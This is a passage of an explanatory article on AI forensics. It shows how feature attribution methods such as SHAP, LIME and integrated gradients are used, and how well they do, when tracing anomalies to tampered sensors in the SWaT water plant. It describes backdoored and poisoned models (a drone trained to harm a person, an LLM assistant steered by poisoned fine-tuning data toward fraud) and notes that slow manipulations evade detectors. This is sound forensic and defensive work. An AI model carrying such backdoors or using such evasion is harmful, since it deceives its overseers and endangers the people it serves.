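# Explaining AI failures as evidence: tracing anomalies with feature attribution

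## What a forensic explanation has to show

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after it has failed, been attacked or been used to cause harm. Investigators collect the traces the system left, reconstruct what it did and why, and present their findings to people who have reason to dispute them, such as a court, a regulator or the other party to a contract. The field takes its standards of evidence from digital forensics, the examination of computers, phones and networks. Many of its analytical tools come from explainable AI, research that tries to explain the outputs of models too complicated to read directly.

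Feature attribution is among the best known of those tools. A feature is one part of a model's input, such as a sensor reading, a patch of an image or a word. A feature attribution method scores each feature by how much it contributed to one output of the model. When that output is an anomaly, meaning that it departs from expected behaviour and needs explaining, an investigator can use the scores to decide where to look first. It is less clear whether a hostile outsider would be persuaded by them.

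*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes forensic work by three conditions: it starts after an incident, its findings must withstand challenge, and the investigator rarely has access to the whole system. A developer debugging a model works under none of these conditions and can alter or retrain it until the fault goes away. An investigator who did that would destroy evidence. Auditing, in the paper's usage, comes before deployment and concerns what a system might do. Operators monitoring a running system collect logs that an investigator will want later, but they do so to keep the service going, without the custody records that evidence needs. Police who use a model to sort seized photographs are doing what *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) calls "AI for forensics", in which the model is a tool of the investigation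 rather than its subject.

### From a definition to a proposal

In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) gave the first working definition of the field as the tools, techniques and protocols for handling digital evidence about failures in AI systems. The field's five questions are what sequence of events and conditions led to the failure, whether malicious actions caused it, who is responsible, whether anyone could have prevented it, and where it took place. They sorted the evidence by source: the training process and its data, the underlying hardware and software, the application around the model, and the model itself. The first open problem they listed was that nobody could reliably explain how complex models reach their decisions.

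Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, reduced the questions to two: did the AI system do it, and why? They imagined a delivery drone that someone had trained to drop its parcel on a person, and built a small experiment around the drone's image recognition. They trained one group of networks without tampering. In a second group, the attacker's pictures replaced the ordinary pictures that should trigger the drop, and in a third, the attacker's pictures were added to the ordinary ones. The overall error rate was 44% in all three groups. On ordinary pictures of the drop target, the error rate rose from 40% to 99% where the attacker had replaced the training pictures, but only to 42% where the attacker had added to them. Testing accuracy on those pictures would have exposed the replacement but missed the addition. To detect the addition, Schneider and Breitinger had to search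 for inputs that triggered the drop when they should not have.

Six years later the same concern reached radio engineering. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks*, published in May, write about networks in which models identify devices, aim beams and schedule traffic. Prevention and defence, they argue, cannot tell an operator what set off an anomaly that has already happened. They divide the work on models into six kinds of inquiry:

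- whether the model is the authorised one
- where it came from
- what a closed model can do
- why its performance fell
- whether it hides malicious behaviour
- who has handled it since training

Of their suggestions for future research, the most important for attribution is to combine feature attribution with the analysis of trigger patterns, which are the features or combinations of features that recur whenever a given anomaly occurs. Investigators could then produce explanations that are "reproducible and comparable across cases".

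The article makes this suggestion in a few sentences and does not test it experimentally; its radio experiment tests other techniques. The terms "reproducible" and "comparable" also need definitions. An explanation is reproducible if another examiner, working from the preserved record, arrives at the same one. This is stricter than repeatability, which requires only that the same examiner get the same explanation when rerunning the same method on the same case. Explanations of different cases are comparable if their scores are based on the same features, scale and baseline, the reference input (or set of inputs) against which the method measures a contribution.

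Staeves and colleagues are much less optimistic, writing that researchers have not yet evaluated explanation methods for their forensic value. Most of the methods need valid input data, which an investigation may not have, and the uncertainty of their results is unquantified, so an expert would struggle to defend them in court. They advise investigators to begin with documents, audit results and version histories, and often to leave the model until last. This advice fits the case they used to check their catalogue of evidence, the investigation of a crash involving an Uber self-driving test vehicle. Most of the 30 AI-related items they found in the case file were policies, procedures and other paperwork about how the company ran its programme.

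Staeves and colleagues also criticized the 2019 definition for covering only failures, since a system that works perfectly can still be evidence of a crime. They based their verdict on explanation methods on the literature, where they found that tests of the methods were missing, and did not run tests themselves. The proposal of Chen and colleagues therefore remains open, and whoever brings an attribution into a dispute bears the burden of proof.

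### Three causes that can look alike

Chen and colleagues name three sources of model anomalies that an explanation should help distinguish. A perturbation is an accidental or deliberate change to one particular input that alters the output, such as dirt on a lens or a burst of radio noise. Drift is a change over time, either in the data a model receives (data drift) or in the relation between inputs and correct answers (concept drift). Data drift occurs when a camera system trained in summer is first used in snow, and concept drift when fraudsters change their habits and a kind of payment that used to be innocent becomes a sign of fraud. Manipulation is deliberate interference with a system's inputs, training data, model or records. One form is the backdoor, a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when its trigger is present.

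Perturbation, drift and manipulation can overlap. "Perturbation" and "drift" describe what changed and how fast, while "manipulation" describes somebody's intention. Schneider and Breitinger mention an attacker who puts a sticker on the ground so that a drone mistakes the spot for a place to drop its parcel, which is both a perturbation and a manipulation. An attacker who nudges a sensor a little further each day creates drift. Different causes can also produce the same wrong answer. A network may mistake one radio device for another because of a tampered model, a change in the radio channel or a hidden backdoor.

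These three are not the only possibilities. Baggili and Behzadan point out that cosmic rays can flip a bit in a processor, an unintended fault that leaves the input unchanged. Dehghantanha and Homayoun insist that investigators also consider the null hypothesis that the model worked as built, nobody attacked it, and the output did harm anyway. An investigator who starts from a list of attacks will be tempted to conclude that one of them occurred.

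### What the investigator can reach

How far anyone can separate these causes depends on their access to the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access and illustrate them with an invented case in which a financial advisory firm uses an assistant built on another company's language model. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction.

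The company that supplied the model has white-box access to its internals, including the weights (the numbers set by training), the training data and the configuration. In the story, it traces the steering to poisoned examples in the data used for fine-tuning, the last round of training. The advisory firm has grey-box access. It has deployment records, such as logs, prompts, the store of documents the assistant consults and a list of the assistant's actions, but cannot inspect the model's internals. It can show that a suspicious entry in the document store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. A regulator with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. It can show that the harmful advice was systematic, but not whether the model or what people entered caused it. It also learns that the supplier has since updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade confidence in the three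 findings as high, medium and low.

The labels have changed meaning over the years. Schneider and Breitinger used "grey box" for a compiled model whose memory use an investigator could observe. They found LIME and SHAP, two attribution methods explained below, of limited help there because neither uses that kind of partial access. Their conclusion does not apply to an investigator who has logs and prompts.

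### How feature attribution works

Take a feature away, and see what happens to the output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this idea at the bottom of 26 explanation methods and connected it with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one compares a case where some circumstance is present with a case that matches it in everything else. Write $D$ for the set of all features and $u(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The simplest score for feature $i$ is then

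$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Most models cannot run with part of their input missing, so a baseline supplies the missing values. For a picture, the baseline may be a black image, and for a sensor, it may be the normal reading.

Scoring features by removing them one at a time goes wrong when the features interact. Take a model with two features, $f(a,b) = a + b + ab$, an input of $(2,1)$ and a baseline of $(0,0)$. The output is $2 + 1 + 2 = 5$, and the baseline output is 0. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output to 1, a loss of 4. Setting $b$ to zero lowers it to 2, a loss of 3. The scores add up to 7 instead of 5 because each removal eliminates the product term, so its value of 2 is counted in both scores.

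The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, solves this by averaging over orders of arrival. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and credit each with the change it brings. Then repeat for every possible order:

| Order | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ first, then $b$ | $2 - 0 = 2$ | $5 - 2 = 3$ |
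| $b$ first, then $a$ | $5 - 1 = 4$ | $1 - 0 = 1$ |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

Feature $a$ receives 3 and feature $b$ receives 2, which sum to the output, 5. Each has its own term plus half of the product. In general, with $n$ features in a set $N$ and a value function $v(S)$ that gives the output when only the features in $S$ are present, the score is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

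The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

The baseline matters as much as the formula. If normal operation had been $(1,1)$ instead of $(0,0)$, the same model's normal output would have been 3. For the same input, feature $b$ would have been at its normal value, so it would score 0, and $a$ would be assigned the whole difference of 2.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned the Shapley value into a general method for explaining models, SHAP. They proved that among additive explanations, those that write an output as a base value plus one score per feature, only the Shapley formula has three properties together: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature scores nothing, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. For the value function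 they chose the average output over inputs that share the known features,

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features. The example above has four subsets, but a model with 50 features has more than a quadrillion, so SHAP programs usually sample or exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

That choice of value function can change which features get credit. The worked example used what Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley, where an absent feature takes its baseline value. The averaging version can credit a feature that the model ignores. In one of their examples, a model squares a feature $y$ and never uses a second feature, $x$. The data contain one rare case in which both equal 5, with an output of 25 against an average of about 2.5. No other case shares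 either value, so knowing $x$ identifies the case as well as knowing $y$ does, and the method gives each feature 11.25. If $x$ were a sensor reading, the attribution would wrongly implicate that sensor. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are statistically independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and sensors in one building or words in one sentence seldom are.

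The uniqueness proof holds once someone has chosen a value function, but it does not determine which one to choose. This weakens the claim in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that SHAP meets the requirements of forensic use because of its mathematical basis.

LIME takes a different route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to imitate the complicated model with a simple one, a local surrogate that need only be right in the neighbourhood of the input in question. The program switches random groups of features off, records the model's output each time, gives more weight to the samples that stay close to the original, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results:

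$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $G$ is the family of permitted simple models, usually linear ones. The vector $z'$ lists which features are on in a sample, and $z$ is the same sample in the form accepted by the model being explained. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks with distance from the original input $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, for instance by limiting the number of features in the explanation. Each feature's score is its coefficient in the fitted simple model.

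The function $f(a,b) = a + b + ab$ has only four on-off combinations of its features. A linear fit that weights them equally, with no penalty, again gives scores of 3 and 2, but its constant is −0.5, so the explanation adds up to 4.5 while the model's output is 5. If the investigator instead defines "near" by halving a sample's weight for each feature switched off, the scores become about 3.33 and 2.33, even though the model is the same.

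LIME can still be very informative. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers also describe limits of the method. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate, meaning one that reflects what the model computed. An explanation based on image patches also cannot express a rule such as "sepia pictures are old", because the tint covers the whole image.

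A third method looks inside the model. The gradient of an output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes, but the rate at the input alone can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the case of an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At a value of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature that did everything scores nothing. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

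$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

These scores also sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. In the running example, the integrals are $2\int_0^1(1+\alpha)\,d\alpha = 3$ for $a$ and $\int_0^1(1+2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2$ for $b$, which match the Shapley values.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with an input of $(1,3)$ and a baseline of $(0,0)$. Along the straight line from baseline to input, the first number is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley method switches the features on one at a time, and because the output stays at zero until both are on, each gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues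 call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". That is a reasonable position for a research paper, but in a dispute between the makers of two components, the choice of method decides whether the report names one of them or both.

Sarpong and Commey conclude, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." An opposing expert therefore has little use for a score without the method, baseline and settings that produced it. The choice of method also depends on access to the model. Integrated gradients needs the model's gradients, which usually means white-box access. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP need only query access, but they make many queries, and those must go to the version of the model that was running during the incident.

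### Four links

Suppose the attribution comes out cleanly. To get from an anomaly to a person or company that must answer for it, an investigator has to establish four things:

1. The record is that of the incident: the inputs, the output and the model under examination are the ones that were in play.
2. The named features drove the output.
3. An identified outside cause altered those features.
4. Someone answers for that cause.

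An invented case shows how much of this chain the attribution scores cover. A warehouse stores vaccines and uses the model $f(a,b) = a + b + ab$ to decide whether a batch has spoiled. Feature $a$ measures how far the thermometer reads above normal, and $b$ measures how long the door has stood open. If the model's output is above 4, the system orders the batch destroyed. It receives $(2,1)$, computes 5 and orders the destruction of a batch that is later found to have been sound. With normal readings of $(0,0)$ as the baseline, the Shapley values are 3 for the thermometer and 2 for the door.

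That is evidence that these features drove the output. An investigator can strengthen it with an intervention test, changing the suspected feature and running the model again to see whether the anomaly goes away. With the thermometer at normal the score falls to 1, and with the door at normal it falls to 2. The batch is not condemned in either case. The test shows that neither reading would have condemned the batch without the other, which the ranking of 3 over 2 does not show. It also guards against attributions that credit a feature the model never uses.

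The thermometer could have read high for different reasons. A lorry may have idled beside the probe for a minute (perturbation), the probe may have been creeping upwards for months (drift), or a former employee with a working password may have written a false value into the system (manipulation). In all three cases the model received $(2,1)$. Shapley values depend only on the model, the input and the baseline, so they are 3 and 2 every time. A better attribution method would not help, because the cases differ only in what happened before the number reached the model. Maintenance records, a second thermometer or a login history could distinguish them. Readings and attributions over several months might also help if the thermometer's share grew slowly, but a saboteur could produce the same pattern by changing the values gradually. Sarpong and Commey warn against confusing attribution with causal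 analysis, because most attribution methods yield associations relative to a chosen reference, and inferring causes from them requires assumptions about how the data arose that people rarely state.

Reproducing the score also doesn't show that the logged input is accurate. An input of $(1,2)$ also produces exactly 5, with Shapley values of 2 for the thermometer and 3 for the door. If that was the true input and someone later swapped the two figures in the log, a rerun would still produce 5, but the attribution would point to the thermometer when the door had contributed more. Only evidence about the log itself, such as a protected copy made at the time, could reveal the swap.

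Even if the login history leads to the former employee, it doesn't settle who is responsible. The warehouse left the password working, and the supplier sold a model that would destroy stock based on readings from one thermometer. Staeves and colleagues observe that a malicious act by an AI system can be attributed to a person only after someone has established what caused the system to act. They list tracing a system's actions back to a user's input among the tasks for which investigators still need new techniques.

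## Which sensor was tampered with in a water treatment plant

An industrial plant's detector takes in dozens of readings, compared with two for the vaccine warehouse's model, and those readings depend on one another. A false water-level reading can keep a pump running, which changes the flow and then the pressure. By the time an alarm sounds, many readings may look wrong even though somebody altered only one. Water treatment is a good place to test whether attribution can find the altered reading, because researchers have deliberately attacked working equipment and recorded what they did.

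### The plant and its alarm

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is a small working plant. It produces about five gallons of treated water a minute in six stages, according to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026). The stages run from raw water storage through chemical dosing, filtration, dechlorination and reverse osmosis to distribution. A control system logs 51 sensors and actuators every second. The actuators are the pumps and valves that carry out the controllers' commands. Each component's name gives its type and stage, so LIT101 is a level sensor in stage 1, AIT504 is a chemical analyser in stage 5, and MV101 is a motorised valve in stage 1.

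The 2015 recording covers seven days of normal operation and four days in which the operators carried out 41 attacks, replacing one or more readings or commands with false values. The labels give each attack's start, end and target. Studies of SWaT usually score their methods on 32 to 36 of its attacks, and not all of them number the attacks the same way. A companion dataset from a water distribution system, WADI, has 15 attacks.

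Detectors for such plants usually learn from the normal days only, since records of real attacks are scarce. A model takes a window of recent readings and predicts the next value of every component. The detector compares each prediction $\hat{x}_j$ with the observed value $x_j$ and averages the squared errors over all $d$ components:

$$E = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2.$$

If $E$ exceeds a threshold, the alarm sounds. The alarm is for the whole plant, so the operator still has to find the cause. The obvious next step is to rank the components by their own errors and inspect the one with the largest error.

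### Source and symptom

That ranking can mislead because the largest errors can belong to components that nobody touched. *From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who freezes the level sensor of the first tank at a low value. The controller then leaves the inflow pump on and the outlet valve shut until the tank overflows. Because the frozen reading is steady, a model that predicts from recent values may soon predict it accurately. Meanwhile, the pump and valve stay in positions they would normally have left long ago, which affects later stages of the plant.

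In one attack in the SWaT recording, the operators raised the reading of AIT504 to 16, which shut down the reverse-osmosis sequence. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) traces how one of its detectors responded. The sensor's own error was too small to set off the alarm. The total error crossed the threshold only when the rest of the plant reacted, more than 100 seconds later, and by then many components had departed from their predicted values.

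An attribution that ranks one of those other components first may be faithful to the detector, because their errors did set off the alarm. But it identifies a symptom of the attack, so faithfulness alone is not enough for an investigator who needs to find the source.

### A test on 156 manipulations

Before Fung and colleagues' study, evidence on this question was limited. One study had used the largest errors to locate eight of ten SWaT attacks, and another had tried two attacks on a different dataset. Fung and colleagues used 47 real attacks from SWaT and WADI, in which the operators had manipulated 67 components, and added 89 manipulations in a chemical plant simulator. They ran two statistical detectors and three neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM).

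Ranking by raw error, at the moment of the alarm, gave these results:

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Manipulated component ranked first | Ranked in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR (statistical) | 128 | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD (statistical) | 130 | 18% | 47% |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 68% |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% |

The statistical detectors caught more of the tampering but were worse at identifying which component had been tampered with. They model each component separately, so a pump that responds correctly to a false reading also looks anomalous. Even with the best detector, the top-ranked component was wrong in about six cases out of ten.

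The researchers then tried eight attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. The other five were counterfactual replacement, which swaps a feature for its normal average; saliency maps, which multiply each input by its gradient; two refinements of gradient methods; and LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security models. Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA did best in a preliminary test on artificial inputs with one altered reading and no other source of error. Each located the altered reading better than raw error did in nearly every setting.

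The order reversed on the actual attacks. Fung and colleagues measured how far down the list the manipulated component came, as a fraction of the list's length, so 0 is best and random ordering would give about 0.5. At the moment of the alarm, raw error averaged 0.14 to 0.19, depending on the neural network, while SHAP averaged 0.19 to 0.22 and LEMNA about 0.24. This may be partly because SHAP, LIME and LEMNA explain a single number, so the researchers, following earlier practice, had them explain the prediction for whichever component had the largest error. If that component was a symptom of the attack, the methods were explaining the wrong component's prediction.

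The timing of the alarm mattered more, because the neural networks took a window of 50 timesteps as input. When an alarm comes a few seconds into an attack, that window holds mostly normal data, and when it comes late, the window is full of the attack's consequences. Attribution usually worked best when the alarm came between 50 and 99 timesteps after the attack started, but only 10 of the CNN's 103 detections came in that range. Another 52 came earlier and 41 came later.

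Fung and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a window that began exactly when the manipulation began. LEMNA's average position improved from 0.246 to 0.112 with the CNN and from 0.242 to 0.083 with the GRU, making it the best of the methods. It did about as well (0.106 with the CNN) on attacks that the detector had missed. Control room operators cannot use this window because they don't know when an undetected attack began. An investigator working from stored data has a better chance of finding out. Someone must then establish the start time from other evidence, and an opponent in the case can ask how the ranking changes if the window moves by a minute.

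Some targets were hard to locate even with the right window. LEMNA placed manipulated sensors at about 0.08 on average and continuous actuators at 0.03, but categorical actuators, such as a valve that is either open or shut, were placed between 0.25 and 0.29. This is probably because the methods treat "open" and "shut" as numbers on a scale, so they measure the effect of moving a valve through positions it never occupies. Small manipulations were also harder to locate than large ones.

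An attacker can exploit these weaknesses. In the simulator, the researchers compared a sudden false value with one that climbed gradually to the same level, using five cases that every neural network eventually detected. With the CNN, the gradual change increased the average detection delay from 200 to 1,232 seconds. It also worsened the tampered sensor's average position in LEMNA's ranking from 0.117 to 0.551, about what random ordering would give. Five cases are few, but the result is expected because the plant has time to adjust to a slow manipulation before the model detects it.

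Raw error did well on sensors and soon after an attack began, while LEMNA and saliency maps did better on continuous actuators and improved as more of the attack entered the window. Fung and colleagues put the three scores on a common scale and added them, giving LEMNA and saliency maps extra weight for actuators. The combined score outperformed each individual score at most moments, including when the start of the attack was unknown, and did best between 25 and 50 seconds after the alarm.

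Their survey of seven people who work with industrial control systems gives an idea of the size of the gain. It asked how useful a list of suspect components would be at various error rates, two of which were close to those of the LSTM detector on SWaT. With a list of ten components, ranking by raw error misses the manipulated one about 40% of the time, and the combination misses it about 20% of the time. Respondents rated a list with the first error rate 1.57 out of 5 for usefulness and a list with the second 2.86. Missing the manipulated component one time in five may be tolerable when a technician only uses the list to decide where to start, but it would make the list a poor basis for an accusation.

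### What to put in a sensor's place

Later work has concentrated on what counts as a feature and what to replace it with, two choices that the 2024 test left largely unchanged. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) changed the first. Its detector looked at ten seconds of data at a time, with 69 values per second because each categorical actuator took up more than one column. Ordinary SHAP treats all 690 values as separate features and adds up the scores for each sensor afterwards. This splits a sensor's influence into many small scores, each of which must be estimated from a sample of combinations. ShaTS groups each component's readings first and switches the whole group on or off together, which leaves 44 features (seven components never changed and were dropped).

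The detector caught 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. Franco de la Peña and colleagues report that ShaTS ranked a manipulated component first in 14 of them and ordinary SHAP in 6, although their attack-by-attack results contain 13 and 5 exact matches. ShaTS also found the right stage of the plant in 19 cases, and SHAP in 8. In an attack on the sensor AIT504, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the total score, while SHAP gave it 17.8% and ranked another sensor slightly higher.

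Two features of the experiment limit how far the comparison generalizes. First, the detector was trained on labelled attacks, and most plants have no such labels. The researchers also divided the recording into short segments and took training and test data from each, so the detector could have been trained on earlier parts of the same attacks it was tested on. Second, the sampling budgets differed. SHAP estimated 690 scores from 3,428 combinations, while ShaTS could use up to 880 combinations for each of its 44 scores, so some of SHAP's scatter may be sampling noise.

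ShaTS uses the usual answer to the second question. When it switches a sensor off, it substitutes readings from a background set of 500 windows, whatever the rest of the plant is doing. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, object to this kind of replacement. Suppose a pump is running and the flow behind it is high. The replacement flow reading may come from a time when the pump was off. The detector then scores a running pump with no flow, which never happens in normal operation, so its response is weak evidence about the incident.

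Their formulas make the difference exact. Let $W$ be the window under investigation, $f(W)$ the detector's anomaly score, $W^{(-j)}$ the readings of every sensor except $j$, and $W'_j$ a replacement series for sensor $j$. The distribution $p$ describes normal operation. Marginal attribution draws the replacement from everything that sensor $j$ normally does:

$$\phi_j^{\text{marg}} = E_{W'_j \sim p(W_j)}\bigl[f(W) - f(W^{(-j)}, W'_j)\bigr].$$

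Conditional attribution draws it only from what sensor $j$ normally does when the other sensors read as they do now:

$$\phi_j^{\text{cond}} = E_{W'_j \sim p(W_j \mid W^{(-j)})}\bigl[f(W) - f(W^{(-j)}, W'_j)\bigr].$$

The two can diverge more widely when the other sensors constrain sensor $j$ more tightly.

The conditional distribution of a whole plant is unknown, so Mishra and colleagues approximate it. They find the three windows from normal days that are most similar to the current one, ignoring sensor $j$. They then copy sensor $j$'s readings from each of the three into the current window, rerun the detector each time, and average the drops in its score. To make the search manageable, they first compress the windows. One variant uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that here reduces each window to eight numbers. The other uses UMAP, a technique designed to keep similar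 windows close together.

Both variants replace one sensor at a time, so their results are simple removal scores and not Shapley values.

The researchers measured top-3 recall: the share of an attack's manipulated components that appear among the three highest scores, averaged over the attacks. On SWaT, with a VAE also serving as the detector, they obtained:

| Method | Top-3 recall | Top-10 recall |
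|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.601 |
| Conditional, UMAP search | 0.481 | 0.638 |
| Conditional, VAE search | 0.537 | 0.694 |

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose form of SHAP, did no better here than picking three of the 51 components at random, which would give an expected recall of 0.059. Conditional replacement did better than KernelSHAP and, by a smaller margin, better than ShaTS.

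The results behind the average of 0.537 were uneven across the 36 attacks. The best variant found every manipulated component in 17 attacks, some of them in 5, and none in the other 14, which are attacks 3, 4, 13, 14, 17, 19, 23, 24, 26, 29, 30, 35, 36 and 37. Even a list of ten missed every target of attacks 4, 13, 14, 29 and 36. The published ShaTS results include the targets of eight of the 14 failures, and six of those eight involved a pump or a valve. That fits the earlier finding about categorical actuators, though the conditional method located manipulated pumps in several other attacks.

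Its successes also differ in strength. The average counts attacks 41 and 28 as full successes, but the level sensor LIT301 received 95% of the total attribution in attack 41, while the correct pump in attack 28 made the top three with about 9%.

The result also depends on settings that an investigator would have to choose. Shortening the window from 50 readings to 5 raised recall to 0.592, and lengthening it to 200 lowered recall to 0.287. With a different detector, the UMAP variant reached 0.569 and overtook the VAE variant. The two variants also didn't always succeed on the same attacks. In attack 1, the VAE search found the manipulated valve, but the UMAP search missed it.

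Mishra and colleagues also tried the method on an operating blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. Process engineers confirmed that the method picked out the correct group of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they examined, although the paper gives no count. The method also highlighted the altered sensor after artificial faults such as a spike, a gradual drift and a complete loss of signal.

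### Higher figures from other tests

Other papers report much better results on the same plant. In *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems*, Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025) modeled which components influence which, then used the model to estimate how the anomaly score would change if a given component returned to normal. They report that their method ranked the true cause first 78.4% of the time and in the top three 91.3% of the time, across SWaT and two other datasets.

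In the same comparison, SHAP had the right answer in its top three 68.7% of the time, more than twelve times the recall that Mishra's team measured for KernelSHAP on SWaT. The detectors, datasets and ways of counting all differ, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare, and neither SHAP result shows how accurate SHAP is in general.

The papers may not agree on the right answers. Homaei and colleagues describe SWaT's attack 1 as a manipulation of the level sensor LIT101, and credit their method with identifying it and with placing the valve MV101 among the affected components. Franco de la Peña and colleagues list MV101 as the target, so they count ShaTS's choice of LIT101 as an error. Mishra and colleagues also count MV101 as the correct answer. Unless the papers number the attacks differently, Homaei and colleagues counted as a success what the other two groups would consider identifying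 an affected component instead of the target.

The paper with the frozen tank sensor reports the most striking accuracy. Evangelatos and colleagues fit a model that assigns a low "energy" to normal combinations of readings and a high one to abnormal combinations, then rank each component by how steeply the energy changes with it. As they included more of the plant's variables, the top-ranked component matched a labelled target more often, eventually almost every time. They compared the method only with GNNExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks, which scored close to zero. They don't give separate results for each attack. Their experiment also doesn't test whether the method is better than conditional attribution, though it may well be.

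They also state that their model records which components depend on each other but doesn't establish the direction of cause. They infer the direction from knowledge of the control logic and the order of events.

### Two sensors on one tank

An example shows why direction is hard to recover from scores. Two level sensors, A and B, measure the same tank and normally agree. The detector scores their difference, $f(a,b) = |a - b|$. Somebody tampers with one of the sensors, and A now reads 9 while B reads 2, so the anomaly score is 7. Both readings are ordinary levels for the tank.

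Conditional replacement gives both sensors the same contribution. In normal operation, A reads 2 whenever B reads 2. Replacing A's reading with 2 lowers the score to 0, so A's contribution is $7 - 0 = 7$. B reads 9 whenever A reads 9, and replacing B's reading with 9 also lowers the score to 0, so B's contribution is 7 too. A Shapley value built on the same conditional averages would remove the double counting and give each sensor 3.5, which is still a tie. An energy of $(a-b)^2$ has a slope of magnitude 14 with respect to either reading, so using the slope also produces a tie.

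The tie is the correct result. The detector registers only the disagreement between the sensors, which is the same whichever one is false. Conditional replacement scores each sensor on the assumption that the other's reading is sound. In a real plant, it assumes this of all the other sensors, including those already reacting to the attack.

Marginal replacement breaks the tie, but only because it assigns a larger contribution to the rarer reading. Suppose the tank stands at 2 for 80% of the time and at 9 for the other 20%. Replacing A's reading of 9 with its usual values gives a disagreement of 0 in 80% of cases and 7 in the rest, an average of 1.4, so A's contribution is 7 − 1.4 = 5.6. The same calculation for B, which reads 2, gives 1.4. If the tank really is at 9 and an attacker has made B report 2, the method ranks the sensor that wasn't tampered with far above the one that was.

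Marginal replacement can also give odd scores when nothing is wrong. When both sensors correctly read 9, the anomaly score is 0, but each sensor gets a contribution of −5.6 because most replacements create a disagreement between the sensors that the tank never produced.

A third sensor, C, would help. If C reads 2 and the detector adds up the differences between all three pairs of sensors, the score is 14. Replacing A with 2 reduces it to 0, while replacing B or C with either 2 or 9 leaves it at 14. The contributions are therefore 14 for A and 0 for each of the others. This identifies the right sensor as long as the attacker altered only one. If the tank is at 9 and the attacker altered both B and C, the scores are the same, and the full contribution is assigned to A, the only accurate sensor. SWaT and WADI both include attacks on several components at once, and Fung and colleagues found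 that LEMNA ranked the manipulated components more than three times as far down the list in those attacks as in single-component attacks.

Evidence from outside the two readings can show which one is wrong. Someone could measure the tank by hand if the water is still there. Later, the investigator can use the flow meters to calculate how much water entered and left since the sensors last agreed, and whether the tank could have reached 9. The history of each reading may also help, since a reading that jumps by 7 in one second does not reflect the real water level.

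To show tampering rather than a fault, the investigator needs evidence of interference. SWaT logs the traffic between its sensors, controllers and supervisory computers. If B's electronics sent a 9 and the controller received a 2, something changed the number on the way, and the network records may show which machine did it. The flow meters and the network log are useful only if the attacker could not alter them as well.

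## Why a receiver accepted the wrong device

The attackers at the water plant changed readings but not the detector. In other cases, someone may have changed the model itself, such as the one a radio receiver uses to recognise devices by their signals.

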